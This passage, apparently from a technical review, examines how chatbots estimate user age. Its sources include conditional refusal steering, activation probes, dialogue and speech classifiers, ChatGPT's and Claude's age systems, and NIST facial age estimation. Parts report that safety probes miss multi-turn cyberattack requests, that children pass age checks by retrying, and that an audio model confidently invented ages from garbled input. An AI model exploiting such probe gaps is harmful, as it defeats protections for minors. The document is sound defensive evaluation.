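The conflict shrinks if the operator limits what the estimate may change. The chatbot can refuse romantic roleplay with a likely minor without guessing which films she likes or using shorter words with her. Steering makes that limit hard to keep, because it adds everything in the direction at once. With gating, the operator can specify exactly what changes. An adult wrongly flagged as a minor would still be refused romantic roleplay, but the chatbot wouldn't change how it explains a tax form to them.

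### Gating

Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, combined steering with a gate. Their software compares the hidden state with a direction for a type of request, such as harmful ones, and adds a refusal direction only if the match passes a threshold:

h′ = h + f · αv, where f is 1 if the match passes the threshold and 0 otherwise

On the model Hermes 2 Pro, this raised the refusal rate from 19.3 to 83.3 percent for harmful requests, but only from 1.0 to 2.4 percent for harmless ones. *GAPS* (2026) describes softer gates, in which *f* can take any value from 0 to 1 and can change with every token. To protect minors, *f* would have to depend on both whether the user is likely a minor and whether the request is one that minors shouldn't get an answer to. If it depended only on age, the chatbot would refuse to help likely minors even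 with chemistry homework.

Gating without steering is a loop that runs after every message from the user:

1. Score the message for "under 18", with a probe or any other classifier.
2. Combine the new score with the earlier ones.
3. Compare the result with a threshold.
4. If it passes, switch to a stricter policy or a different model, or ask for proof of age.

Google already uses probes on hidden states to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in public versions of Gemini. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the work behind them. These probes classify requests rather than users, but several of the engineering problems are the same.

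Clues to age may be scattered over many messages, and the Gemini probes did worse on attacks spread out in this way. The probe that the researchers selected missed 9 percent of attacks in short prompts and 26 percent of those that built up over several turns. A simple linear probe that averaged over the whole text missed 63 percent of the gradual attacks and 99 percent of those inside very long prompts, where harmless text diluted the signal. Keeping only the highest score avoids the dilution, but one probe that did so flagged 82 percent of long harmless prompts. An age gate would face the same tradeoff. Averaging would hide a single mention of eighth grade in a long conversation about something else, while keeping the maximum would eventually flag any adult who talked long enough to say something childish.

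A common compromise is a running average that gives recent messages more weight:

s(t) = a · p(t) + (1 − a) · s(t − 1)

Here *p(t)* is the score of message *t*, and *a* sets how quickly old scores lose weight. The table uses *a* = 0.5, a starting value of 0.40 and invented scores for the 15-year-old's messages.

| Message | Score | Running average | One threshold, at 0.6 | On at 0.6, off below 0.3 |
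|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for a boyfriend roleplay | 0.40 | 0.40 | Off | Off |
| Mentions Thursday's chemistry test | 0.90 | 0.65 | On | On |
| Asks for a pancake recipe | 0.35 | 0.50 | Off | On |
| Says her mother takes the phone at ten | 0.95 | 0.73 | On | On |
| Asks for a translation | 0.40 | 0.56 | Off | On |
| Asks about the weather | 0.30 | 0.43 | Off | On |

With one threshold, the protections switch on and off four times in six messages. She could resume the roleplay right after asking for a pancake recipe. A lower threshold for turning the protections off prevents this repeated switching, but it also keeps a misflagged adult in the restricted version for longer.

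The average has another flaw, which is that pancakes count as evidence of adulthood. A better method multiplies odds:

odds after the message = odds before × (how often minors write such a message / how often adults do)

If a well-calibrated probe was trained on equal numbers of minors and adults, the ratio in brackets is p / (1 − p). Suppose one user in ten is a minor, so the starting odds are 1 to 9. The message about the chemistry test scores 0.90, a ratio of 9, which raises the chance that the user is a minor from 10 to 50 percent. The message about the phone curfew scores 0.95, a ratio of 19, which then raises it to 95 percent. A message that minors and adults write equally often has a ratio of 1 and doesn't change the estimate.

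This calculation assumes each message adds new evidence. Five messages about the same chemistry test would count as five clues, and the operator would become far too confident. The probe must also score each message by itself, because the hidden state at the latest message already reflects the earlier ones.

### Thin evidence and shared devices

When a user opens with only a request for roleplay, the odds that she is a minor stay about where they started, and no way of combining scores will help. The Gemini researchers used two thresholds to handle uncertain cases. Their software used the probe's result when the score was very low or very high and sent the rest, about 8 percent, to a larger language model. The combination made fewer errors than either part alone, though the margins of error were wide. This may help less with age, since a much stronger model also failed to predict the ages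 of real users in the study by Neplenbroek and colleagues.

The remaining option is to decide based on the request. For a pancake recipe or a message about self-harm, the operator doesn't need to know the user's age. For romantic roleplay, it can refuse until it knows more about the user's age, or ask for proof of age. The better choice depends on how the operator weighs missing a minor against misflagging an adult.

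*Implicit Minor Detection from Multi-Turn Dialogue in High-Risk AI Interactions* (2026) points out that apparent evidence of a user's age may be hypothetical, refer to the past, or concern someone else. For example, a father may ask what to tell his 13-year-old, or a novelist may ask for a page from a schoolgirl's diary. A gate that reacts only to mentions of age and school will restrict both users.

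The person typing can also change. If a man lends his laptop to his son, the boy's age estimate starts from his father's long record of adult messages. The running average adapts quickly, since with a = 0.5 all messages before the last four have a combined weight of only 6 percent. But real clues that a user is a young girl lose their weight just as fast. An operator could keep two scores, a fast one for the current conversation and a slow one for the account. Using the fast score, the operator would restrict the boy within a few messages, and the father would have his usual chatbot again in the next conversation. Only a pattern over many conversations would change how the operator treats the account.

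A gate that requests proof of age should hold back the request if the model's age score crosses the threshold just as a girl discloses self-harm.

### Would a plain instruction do as well?

The simplest alternative to steering is to tell the model in its system prompt, the operator's standing instructions, that the user is a child. *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* tested this on 13 models, scoring their answers from 1 to 5 for safety, suitability for the age group, emotional support and related qualities. Hints in the question raised the average score by 0.89 points. An instruction that the user was between 7 and 11 raised it by 1.67 points, and every model then scored above 3.8.

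That looks like a much better result than the one Misra and colleagues got by stating that the user was a teen, but the two tests differed in task as well as wording. One measured how well a model explains difficult things to young children, and the other measured whether it recommends adult films to teenagers, so a good result on the first doesn't imply a good result on the second. A longer instruction could close some of the gap by spelling out what the age implies, such as recommending nothing rated for adults. *SaplingGuard* (2026) goes further and uses a profile of the adolescent and the earlier conversation to assess the risk of each request before the model answers. It works with different chatbots without changing them, so a gate could switch it on for likely minors.

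Studies that directly compare instructing a model with changing its hidden states have had mixed results. Lee and colleagues found that conditional steering usually kept models to a permitted topic better than a prompt did. Yan and colleagues found that asking Llama-3-8B to ignore demographics cut age-typed films by 7.3 and 5.4 points in the two tests on age. Deleting the direction did not reduce them in either test. On Qwen3-8B, the same request increased them.

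The written instruction is practical for an operator because it needs no access to the model's internals, it can be kept when the model changes, and a parent or regulator can read it. The operator still needs a gate to decide which users receive it. Steering would be worth adding only if it improved on the instruction and gate together. None of these studies steered a model with an age direction and then scored the answers for child safety. An operator could test whether steering helps by running the same teenage conversations with the written instruction, with steering and with both, and counting the unsuitable answers and needless refusals.

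## How accurately can age be told from a conversation?

A gate's accuracy depends on the age score it uses, and none of the probe studies measured that score on real minors. Other researchers have asked language models directly whether a written conversation or a recording comes from a minor. Companies also predict users' ages on live accounts, but most don't publish their error rates.

### Written conversations

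*Implicit Minor Detection from Multi-Turn Dialogue in High-Risk AI Interactions*, by Xiaohan Zhang and colleagues, tests whether minors can be identified from text conversations. The researchers built 8,328 synthetic dialogues in Chinese. About half derive from anonymised requests for psychological support, and the rest are study questions based on 24 school textbooks and 15 adult courses or examinations.

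The adults in the dialogues are deliberately easy to mistake for minors. Some are young adults whose troubles sound like a teenager's, and others are studying for a degree or a professional qualification, so a word like "exam" doesn't show that the user is a minor. The user's age or stage of life is explicit in the 5,830 training dialogues but has to be inferred in the 1,665 test dialogues. A classifier that had only learned to look for statements like "I'm in eighth grade" would find none in the test dialogues.

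The table shows how well four methods performed. The last column can be calculated from the other two and the number of minors (833) and adults (832) in the test.

| Method | Share of minors found (recall) | Share of flagged users who were minors (precision) | Share of adults flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese RoBERTa, a small text model trained on the task | 0.636 | 0.674 | 31% |
| Aegis-Guard, a content-safety model trained on the task | 0.528 | 0.896 | 6% |
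| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, asked directly | 0.882 | 0.832 | 18% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite inside the researchers' system | 0.904 | 0.936 | 6% |

The bottom two rows use the same language model. In the last row, software shows the model up to three similar training dialogues, has it record its evidence in a form, and checks the form for gaps and contradictions. A second model, DeepSeek-V3, repeatedly proposed changes to the instructions, and the researchers' software kept a change only if it improved results on a separate set of dialogues without causing problems elsewhere. Compared with asking the model directly, this system cut the share of adults wrongly flagged as minors by two thirds, but the share of minors it missed fell only from one in eight to about one in ten.

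Half the people in the test were minors, so the precision (the share of flagged users who are minors) was higher than it would be on a live service with a smaller share of minors. If one user in ten is a minor and the error rates stay the same, precision is about 62 percent. If one in fifty is a minor, it drops to 23 percent.

The error rates would probably be different on a real platform. Every test dialogue comes from a process meant to produce a recognisable minor or adult, but a real teenager can talk to a chatbot for a week without giving any hint of their age. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't establish how the system would do on a real platform. A newer model might do better than Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which is small by late-2026 standards. But a stronger model may not be enough, since Kimi K2.6, which is far stronger, could not guess the ages of real adults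 in the study by Neplenbroek and colleagues.

### Whose age does a clue describe?

Much of the system's design deals with a problem that the word-count classifiers and probes of the earlier studies didn't have to solve. In those studies the clues to age nearly always described the user. In ordinary conversation they often describe someone else, as in the earlier examples of the father and the novelist. These invented messages all mention the same school test:

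| Message | Whom the clue describes | What it suggests about the user |
|---|---|---|
| "I have a maths test on Thursday." | The user now | A pupil or a student |
| "My son has a maths test on Thursday." | The user's child | An adult |
| "I failed every maths test in eighth grade." | The user in the past | Older than eighth grade, perhaps by one year or by forty |
| "Write a story about a girl with a maths test on Thursday." | A fictional character | Nothing |
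| "Is this maths test too hard for eighth grade?" | Pupils in general | Perhaps a teacher |

A classifier that responds to talk of school would give these messages similar scores. Adding up the scores over a long conversation makes the problem worse, because a teacher who plans lessons every evening talks about school more than most pupils do.

In Zhang and colleagues' system, the model must copy a short quotation from the dialogue for each clue and record whom it is about before using it. Remarks about other people, memories of school, quoted material and the chatbot's own guesses don't count as evidence of the user's present age. Among the remaining clues, a school assignment or a lasting adult responsibility takes priority. Weak clues such as a low mood or a quarrel with parents count only if several agree and no stronger clue contradicts them.

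When the researchers dropped the requirement to quote the dialogue, the share of minors found fell from 90.4 to 86.1 percent, while precision rose slightly. Quoting seems to help the model use faint clues scattered over several messages. When the researchers removed the similar dialogues and the information about time, the system found 92 percent of minors but flagged about 14 percent of adults instead of 6.

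Zhang and colleagues wanted to avoid profiling people without a reason, so they used a separate step to decide whether a request calls for an age judgement. On test requests that did call for one, this step started the judgement 86 percent of the time, up from 72 percent before they tuned it. An operator using such a step would have to count its misses as well as the classifier's. If the two kinds of miss are unrelated, the two steps together find about 0.86 × 0.90, or 77 percent, of the minors they should find.

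If the evidence is insufficient, the system labels the user an adult. A 15-year-old who opens by asking only for a boyfriend roleplay would get the adult version. Zhang and colleagues note that this label doesn't verify adulthood, and that an operator could instead ask the user a question or apply cautious rules. The default may matter more than the classifier for users who reveal little about themselves.

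### How well do people do?

The researchers also gave 40 of the test dialogues, mostly difficult ones, to 50 adults aged 20 to 30, who labelled 72.6 percent correctly on average. Accuracy was 83 percent on the easy dialogues, 66 percent on the hard ones and 55 percent on the five boundary cases, barely better than chance. Readers were wrong about a fifth of the time even when they gave the highest confidence rating.

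On the same 40 dialogues, three runs of the system scored 60, 77.5 and 65 percent, so two of the three did worse than the average reader's 72.6 percent. The system's results on the full test are not a fair comparison with the readers' score and don't show that the software beats people. The three runs used the same language model and tuning method and scored almost alike on the full test, which suggests that scores on only 40 dialogues should be treated with caution.

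A majority vote of the 50 readers did better than either, with 87 percent correct on the 38 dialogues where the vote wasn't tied. Both tied dialogues were with minors. Most of the dialogues therefore contain enough information to tell a minor from an adult, even though a single reader often misses it. With only 40 dialogues, these percentages are imprecise, but they suggest that much of the remaining error comes from the conversations and that a better classifier wouldn't remove it.

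### Speech

Young children tend to talk to a chatbot rather than type, and a voice contains clues to age that the words don't. *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety* (Stewart, Kraus and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models that accept audio can use those clues. The researchers used recordings of 28 American children aged 5 to 10 and of 250 schoolchildren aged roughly 8 to 11. For each clip, they asked the model whether the speaker was over 13, whether the speaker was over 18, and how old the speaker was, asking each question three times.

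Every child was under 13, so the right answer to the first question was always no. The table gives the percentage of yes answers.

| Recordings | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o Audio Preview | Nemotron 3 Nano Omni |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ages 5–10, reading a script, 6 seconds | 3.6 | – | 23.8 |
| Ages 5–10, speaking freely, 6 seconds | 9.5 | – | 39.5 |
| Ages 5–10, script with varying background noise, 6 seconds | 6.1 | – | 17.4 |
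| Ages 8–11, speaking freely, 30 seconds | 11.6 | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| Ages 8–11, speaking freely, 6 seconds | 15.5 | 42.5 | 29.7 |

These are large errors for an easy version of the task. Nobody in the recordings was close to 18, yet every model that answered estimated that some of the children were over 18. Gemini's estimates did rise with the children's true ages, but on the scripted clips they were off by 1.5 years on average, compared with 1.1 years for a program that answered "7" for every child.

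The voice still helped a great deal. When Stewart and colleagues gave the models written transcripts of the 30-second clips, Gemini and GPT-4o each placed the speaker over 13 in more than half of their answers. With the audio, they did so in 11.6 and 2.5 percent of answers, respectively. Many voice products turn speech into text before the language model receives it, so they lose this advantage. The comparison also matters for text-based prediction in general, because transcripts of nine-year-olds talking in a classroom may contain little that sounds like a nine-year-old, unlike the text of the role-played children in the probe studies.

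The study included no adults, so it can't show how often these models would mistake an adult for a child, or how well they would tell a 17-year-old from a 19-year-old. A model that answered no to every question would have scored perfectly. The researchers also didn't test software built specifically to judge age from speech, which may do better than a general model.

#### Retries and refusals

An error rate per answer understates the problem if a child can try again. Suppose each attempt has a chance *r* of passing a child as over 13, and the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of *n* attempts passes is

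1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

For Gemini on the noisy recordings, r was 0.061 and the researchers asked about each child 27 times, so the formula gives 82 percent. The actual figure was 67.9 percent, or 19 of the 28 children. It was lower because the errors clustered on certain children, but it was still eleven times the rate per answer. The 27 attempts covered nine noise conditions, so a child who retried in one quiet room might succeed less often.

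The operator can largely avoid this by combining attempts instead of accepting the first one that passes. None of the 28 children got a wrong answer from Gemini most of the time. But on the 6-second clips of the older children, a majority vote still placed 12 to 38 percent of them over 13, depending on the model.

Refusals can change the error rate even more. Language models often decline to guess a person's age, and researchers usually leave refusals out of their calculations. An operator has to do something with the user anyway. If *a* is the share of attempts that get a usable answer and *e* is the error rate among those answers, then

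error rate if no answer means "child" = a · e

error rate if no answer means "adult" = a · e + (1 − a)

GPT-4o gave a usable answer in about 35 percent of attempts on the 6-second clips, and 42.5 percent of those answers were wrong. Treating the speaker as a child whenever there was no usable answer lowers the error rate to 14.7 percent, while treating the speaker as an adult raises it to 80.1 percent, though the model's ability to judge age is the same in both cases. A company could truthfully advertise the lower figure without mentioning that it is low mostly because the model often gave no usable answer. Under that policy, adults whose age the model failed to estimate would be put in the children's version.

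#### Failures without a warning

Stewart and colleagues ran into three faults that produced no error message. In the first round of tests, the software library that sent recordings to Gemini encoded them twice, so the model received an unreadable string instead of a child's voice. It still returned a confident age for 70 of 84 clips and described the mature resonance of the children's voices. Its estimates averaged 36.8 years, while the children's true average age was 7.4. Updating the library changed the estimate for one 7-year-old from 48 to 7. The researchers had spent months looking for the cause in background noise and recording quality.

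The second fault arose when OpenAI retired GPT-4o Audio Preview in May 2026 and replaced it with gpt-audio, which refused all 924 attempts at each of the two yes-or-no questions. When the researchers asked for an age, some replies were just an offer to help and a request for the clip they had already sent. They couldn't rule out that the audio had failed to arrive. An operator that had tested its age check on the old model would have had no working check on the new one, and the check's error rate would have been 0 or 100 percent depending on how the operator handled refusals.

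Some of the models' answers also contradicted each other. In 264 of 8,340 pairs of answers, a model classified the same speaker as not over 13 but over 18. Nemotron's answers depended heavily on the wording of the question. When asked whether children speaking freely were over 13, it answered yes for 39.5 percent of clips, but when asked for their age as a number, it gave one over 13 for only 8.9 percent of the same clips.

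A simple rule can reduce errors from contradictions between the model's answers. If a speaker counts as over 13 only when the model both says so and gives an age of at least 13, the error rate falls below 3 percent in ten of the twelve combinations of model and recordings. Retries also weaken this rule. In the worst case, 23.6 percent of children passed at least once in three attempts.

A probe on hidden states would be equally vulnerable to the other two faults. Its formula returns a number between 0 and 1 for any input, including hidden states from a model it wasn't trained on. An operator could catch most such failures by regularly running the whole system on a fixed set of conversations from people of known age, which is close to what Stewart and colleagues recommend.

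### OpenAI's age prediction

OpenAI began rolling out age prediction on ChatGPT in January 2026. According to its announcement, the system uses the age of the account, the hours when the user is active, patterns of use over time and the user's stated age. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, a help page current in autumn 2026, adds the general topics a user talks about. The system therefore uses the content of conversations as well as account behaviour, but general topics are much less detailed than the evidence Zhang and colleagues' system collects. The topic "middle-school homework", for example, fits a pupil, a parent and a teacher equally well.

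OpenAI's default is the opposite of theirs, because it applies the teen protections when it is unsure of a user's age. The company doesn't say how unsure it has to be, and that threshold determines how many adults get the teen version.

A prediction can also change, so an adult who has used the ordinary version for a year may get an email saying the account has moved to the teen version. The account keeps working with teen protections, and its owner can appeal through the settings. The appeal goes to Persona, an outside identity-checking company, which asks for a live selfie, a government ID or both, depending on the country. If Persona confirms that the user is 18 or older, ChatGPT lifts the protections.

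After that, OpenAI stops running age prediction on the account. This spares adults from having to prove their age twice, but if the selfie check mistakes a 16-year-old for an adult, age prediction will never correct the error, even if later conversations suggest the user is a minor. After an appeal, the error rate therefore depends only on the external check.

Neither the January announcement nor the help page gives an error rate. The only public figure comes from a March 2026 Wall Street Journal report on OpenAI's plans for an "adult mode" with erotic text chats, which the company had postponed earlier that month. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, the Journal reported that the system had at times classed about 12 percent of minors as adults, and that about 100 million people under 18 used ChatGPT each week. Keegan's *Amid safety failures,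 ChatGPT’s planned “adult mode” caused concern within OpenAI* gives the same 12 percent but omits "at times", so the figure could be a typical rate or a temporarily high one. No newer rate appears to be public.

The 12 percent probably shouldn't be applied to all 100 million minors, which would give 12 million missed a week, because it may not cover teenagers who gave their true age at sign-up and got the protections without any prediction. ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users in September, so 100 million minors would be roughly one in ten users, which matches the first of the two base rates used earlier.

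The 12 percent is also hard to judge because nobody has published the share of adults wrongly flagged as minors. The service has some 900 million adult users, so each percentage point would be about nine million people. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* described adults stuck in the teen version after the global rollout, but the error rate can't be estimated from complaints.

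### A week of talking like a 13-year-old

The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* is the closest thing to an outside test of the system. Its testers told ChatGPT they were 13 and stayed in the adult version, as described in the opening section. *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (Fowler, 2026) gives more detail from inside the institute. Over a week, testers sent about 1,000 prompts from accounts registered to adults, and none of the accounts switched to the teen version. The testers wrote about starting puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework before they stated an age outright.

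This result is consistent with the 12 percent figure, because most of the signals OpenAI lists build up slowly and a week-old account has little history. The testers had also given an adult's age and may have been active at the same hours as adults. A real 13-year-old who logs on every afternoon after school might trigger the system after a month. But the test shows that the system can fail to act on even the plainest evidence in a conversation for at least a week, which is long enough for the exchange about self-harm in the opening example.

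The chatbot used the stated age in its answers, remarking in one reply on how differently people develop at 13, while a separate system continued to classify the account as an adult's. An operator could fix this without a probe by having the model or a text classifier report stated ages to the system that sets the account's age group. A prank or a first-person story could then change the age group by mistake, but the user could reverse the change on appeal.

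### What other companies do

Anthropic uses age prediction for a different purpose, because it doesn't allow anyone under 18 to use its chatbot, Claude. It has new users affirm that they are adults. If someone later mentions being younger, a classifier flags the conversation for review, and the company disables accounts that it confirms belong to minors. Anthropic described these measures in a post from the time of its Claude Opus 4.5 model, and said it was developing another classifier to detect subtler signs in a conversation that a user is a minor.

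By mid-2026 Anthropic had also begun using evidence of age from outside the conversation. SQ Magazine reported in June that a revised policy lets Anthropic request age verification from existing users who show signs of being under 18. Anthropic's *Minimum age requirement access restriction* explains that in some American states the mobile app also blocks users whom the phone's app store has identified as minors. The model sometimes asks about age when a conversation turns to a sensitive subject, but Common Sense Media (2026) found that it did so inconsistently and that users could get past the check by starting a new chat.

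Wrongly predicting that an adult is a child does more harm at Anthropic, which closes accounts, than at OpenAI, which only switches on a few restrictions. In May 2026 a user wrote in *Help with age verification* (2026), a post on a forum for blind and low-vision users of Apple products, that Anthropic had paused the account over signs that a child was using it. The user said the face check repeatedly failed to determine their age and the verification link would expire in 28 days. One post can't show how common this is, but it illustrates why a company needs to be surer of a prediction before closing an account than before restricting one.

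Stewart and colleagues list Meta and OpenAI among the developers that build age prediction into their products. In 2025, Google began using account activity to estimate which of its American users were minors, and Character.AI announced its own age model to work alongside outside checks.

OpenAI and Anthropic don't mention hidden states in any of these descriptions. Either could still be using them, since "classifier" can mean a probe as well as a separate program that reads the text. Google already runs probes on Gemini to catch requests for help with cyberattacks, so engineering probably isn't the main obstacle. Labelled data is harder to get, because a company would need conversations from many minors whose ages it had verified, and the users who verify their age on appeal are mostly adults.

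### When the chatbot does know

In *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), OpenAI promised stronger protections from 18 August for accounts identified as belonging to teenagers, including alerts to parents in certain high-risk situations and a chatbot that doesn't encourage emotional dependence. The teen version is a set of instructions, classifiers and settings rather than a separate model. ChatGPT switches it on for accounts it classifies as belonging to 13- to 17-year-olds, which makes it a large-scale example of gating.

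The institute had already tested ChatGPT on teen accounts in July and early August. After the launch, it repeated the same prompts on the same kinds of accounts, for a total of more than 4,000 prompts. ChatGPT more often encouraged teenagers to talk to an adult they trust, but other results got worse. Among the prompts clinicians had marked as needing a crisis resource, the share of answers naming a hotline fell from 33 to 23 percent. Referrals to a specific medical or mental health professional fell from 68 to 58 percent.

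The comparison can't prove that the teen version caused the decline. OpenAI may have changed the underlying model in the same weeks, and the institute's summary omits the number of prompts behind each percentage. But the teen version didn't raise crisis referrals to the level the clinicians wanted.

The parental alerts failed more clearly. Testers set up more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent and talked openly about suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating, sometimes for an hour. None of these parents got an alert. The only four alerts came from accounts with weeks of conversations about sensitive topics, so the institute suspects that the system responds more to accumulated history than to the severity of what a teenager says. OpenAI later disclosed that alerts can take several hours to become active on a newly linked account. Fowler replies that testers also saw failures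 well after that.

The way the chatbot responded to lonely users didn't improve either. When a tester wrote that her friends thought she talked to it too much, it answered, "You don't have to stop talking to me."

ChatGPT had the right age group for all these accounts from the start, so neither a more accurate prediction nor an identity document would have changed the result.

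## How do external age checks work, and how accurate are they?

An external age check uses evidence from a document, a face, a company's records or a phone instead of the conversation. Another company usually runs the check, and the chatbot operator may receive only a yes or a no. OpenAI already relies on external checks to correct its age predictions, since adults wrongly placed in ChatGPT's teen version can appeal with a live selfie or a government ID.

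### Identity documents

The user photographs a passport, driving licence or identity card and then takes a live selfie. Software looks for signs of forgery, reads the birth date and calculates the age. A genuine document may belong to someone else, so a neural network also turns the document photo and the selfie into two lists of numbers. If the lists are similar enough, the software concludes that both photos show the same person. A *liveness check* tests whether the selfie shows a living person rather than a printed photo or a replayed video. The operator can ask for the birth date, the age, or only whether the user is at least 18.

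Document checks give an exact age when users present their own genuine documents. Errors occur when the software accepts a forgery, can't read a photo or makes a mistake in matching the user's face to the document. A 16-year-old can use her older sister's licence if the face match is too lenient, but a match that is too strict turns away a woman whose own licence photo is nine years old.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests the face-matching step. In August 2026, the leading algorithms' results on its established benchmarks were converging, and developers had begun to compete on difficult photos and on accuracy across demographic groups (Singal, 2026, *NIST 1:1 results show facial verification accuracy race is tightening*). A September update showed persistent gaps in accuracy between those groups (Singal, 2026, *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders,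 persistent demographic disparities*). These results don't give the error rate of the whole check, because matching is only one step.

### Facial age estimation

A face check needs no document. *Explaining facial age estimation* (Rijo, 2026) describes four steps: software finds the face in the picture, runs a liveness check to confirm that a real person is present, estimates the age with a neural network, and compares the estimate with a required age. The network is trained on photos of people of known age and doesn't identify the user. The operator usually learns only whether the user passed.

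Some estimators can run on the user's own device. A model from the Swiss company Privately takes up less than 20 megabytes and needed about 64 milliseconds per estimate in NIST's test, the company's chief executive said in Biometric Update's *Latest NIST FATE sees two new algorithms, fresh focus on interocular distance*.

Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues (2024), in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation*, describe how NIST tests such software. They ran it on about 11 million photos from visa applications, immigration offices, border crossings and arrests. Their main measure is the *mean absolute error* (MAE):

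MAE = (1/N) Σ |estimated age − true age|

If the software estimates three people aged 17, 19 and 24 to be 20, 18 and 26, it is off by 3, 1 and 2 years, so its mean absolute error (MAE) is 2 years. MAE ignores the direction of errors, so software that overestimates everyone's age by two years has the same MAE as software that underestimates it by two years, although only overestimates let minors pass as adults.

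On the photos that NIST used in 2014, the best mean absolute error (MAE) has fallen from 4.3 years to 3.1. In NIST's August 2025 report, the best MAE for people aged 18 to 24 was between 1.9 and 2.6 years, depending on the set of photos. In January 2026 Biometric Update relayed a figure of 1.71 years for an algorithm from the British company Yoti, but Yoti's chief executive chose that figure, and it covers only white men aged 18 to 30 in police photos.

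Algorithms can consistently misjudge the same person's age, so averaging estimates from several photos doesn't necessarily remove the error. The six algorithms in NIST's first round overestimated the artist Noah Kalina's age by about five years across nearly 2,000 self-portraits. Estimates also changed during a one-minute video of a NIST researcher, even while he sat almost still, and changed more when he talked, smiled or frowned.

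#### Why services ask for an estimated age of 25

Suppose a service admits anyone whose estimated age is at least 18, and its software has an MAE of 2.6 years. If the errors follow a bell curve, their standard deviation σ is about 1.25 times the MAE, or 3.3 years. The chance that a person of true age *a* gets an estimate of at least *T* is then

P = 1 − Φ((T − a) / σ)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. A typical 17-year-old is halfway to the next birthday, so *a* is 17.5. With *T* = 18, the formula gives 44 percent. The service would admit almost half of all 17-year-olds and turn away an equal share of 18-year-olds.

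Services therefore add a buffer. A service for people over 18 commonly requires an estimated age of at least 25, which the industry calls the *challenge age*. Anyone with a lower estimate has to pass a second check, such as showing an identity document.

The table shows the results such a service would produce for 1,000 people of each age. The service is assumed to use an algorithm that the French company Idemia submitted in June 2025, one of the best in that year's August edition. The figures for ages 17 to 20 are NIST's measurements on photos from immigration offices, averaged over both sexes and six regions of birth. The figures for ages 21 to 24 come from the formula, using the algorithm's MAE of 2.6 years on these photos.

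| True age | Admitted after the face scan | Sent to a second check | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 19 | 981 | Measured |
| 18 | 30 | 970 | Measured |
| 19 | 57 | 943 | Measured |
| 20 | 102 | 898 | Measured |
| 21 | 140 | 860 | Formula |
| 22 | 220 | 780 | Formula |
| 23 | 320 | 680 | Formula |
| 24 | 440 | 560 | Formula |

About 5,700 of the 7,000 adults aged 18 to 24, or four in five, need a second check. Among 18-year-olds the share is 97 percent, so for most of them the face scan is an extra step before they show a document. The formula is only a rough guide. It predicts 84 admissions for 20-year-olds, but NIST measured 102.

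The same algorithm sends older adults to a second check much less often. With every age from 18 to 71 weighted equally, it sent 14 percent of adults to one. The share would be much higher for a chatbot popular with students, because more of its adult users would be close to 18.

Raising the required estimate from 25 to 28 cuts the share of 17-year-olds admitted from 1.9 to 0.7 percent, but raises the share of adults sent to a second check from 14 to 19 percent. An operator's choice of software matters more than this increase. With a required estimate of 25, Yoti's latest algorithm in the same edition admitted 6.7 percent of 17-year-olds, and one from the Chinese developer Hangzhuo AIlu admitted 52 percent.

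#### Results from 2026

Average errors and demographic gaps were falling among the newest algorithms by 15 May 2026, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*. When only people estimated to be at least 25 were admitted, the German company Dermalog's algorithm admitted the smallest share of minors, at 1.7 percent with a margin of one percentage point.

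That is higher than the 0.3 percent that NIST gave for Idemia's algorithm in August 2025, but the older figure doesn't fit NIST's data. It is a weighted average over ages 13 to 17. The oldest should count most, because NIST assumes that 60 percent of 17-year-olds would try to get in, compared with 1.1 percent of 13-year-olds. Idemia's measured rates were 1.9 percent at 17 and 0.8 percent at 16. If there were equal numbers of children at each age, NIST's stated weights would give about 1.4 percent. The apparent rise may therefore come from a change in the calculation rather than from worse software.

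NIST updated its results again on 29 July, according to Rijo. Singal (2026) reported in *NIST age estimation results show why the best algorithm depends* that the ranking of the algorithms now depends on the ages that matter most to the operator, the demographic groups, the image resolution and the required age. An operator can't just pick the top-ranked algorithm, because a ranking for alcohol sales may not suit a chatbot used by 14-year-olds.

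### Sex, birthplace and skin tone

NIST uses region of birth as a stand-in for ethnicity. In *innovatrics_003* (2026), its report card for one algorithm, East Africa covers Ethiopia, Kenya, Somalia, Sudan and Tanzania. NIST doesn't measure skin tone, which Hanaoka and colleagues consider technically difficult to read from photos. They also expect the software to respond to many other features too, such as cheekbones and eyebrows.

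The next table gives the percentage of 17-year-olds whom five algorithms from the August 2025 edition took for 25 or older.

| Developer | Girls born in East Africa | Girls born in Eastern Europe | Boys born in East Africa | Boys born in Eastern Europe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idemia | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Regula | 7 | 2 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Yoti | 11 | 5 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Innovatrics | 17 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Dermalog | 11 | 31 | 7 | 6 |

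Some groups are small, with margins of error of up to five percentage points, but several gaps are far larger than that. All five algorithms missed more girls than boys from the same region. Four did worst, or tied for worst, with girls born in East Africa, but Dermalog's did worst with girls born in Eastern Europe, so light skin does not guarantee an accurate estimate.

An update can make an algorithm's age estimates more accurate for one group but not for another. Under a rule that admitted only people estimated to be 25 or older, the 2023 algorithm from the Lithuanian company Neurotechnology let through 84 percent of 17-year-old boys born in West Africa. The 2024 version let through 10 percent of them, but it still let through 37 percent of 17-year-old boys born in East Asia, about the same share as before.

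Biometric Update reports that in the May 2026 results, an algorithm from Entrust wrongly placed 12.8 percent of men below the required age, but only 6.0 percent of women. If software tends to overestimate women's ages, fewer women have to find a document, but more girls get access to the adult chatbot and are exposed to its dangers.

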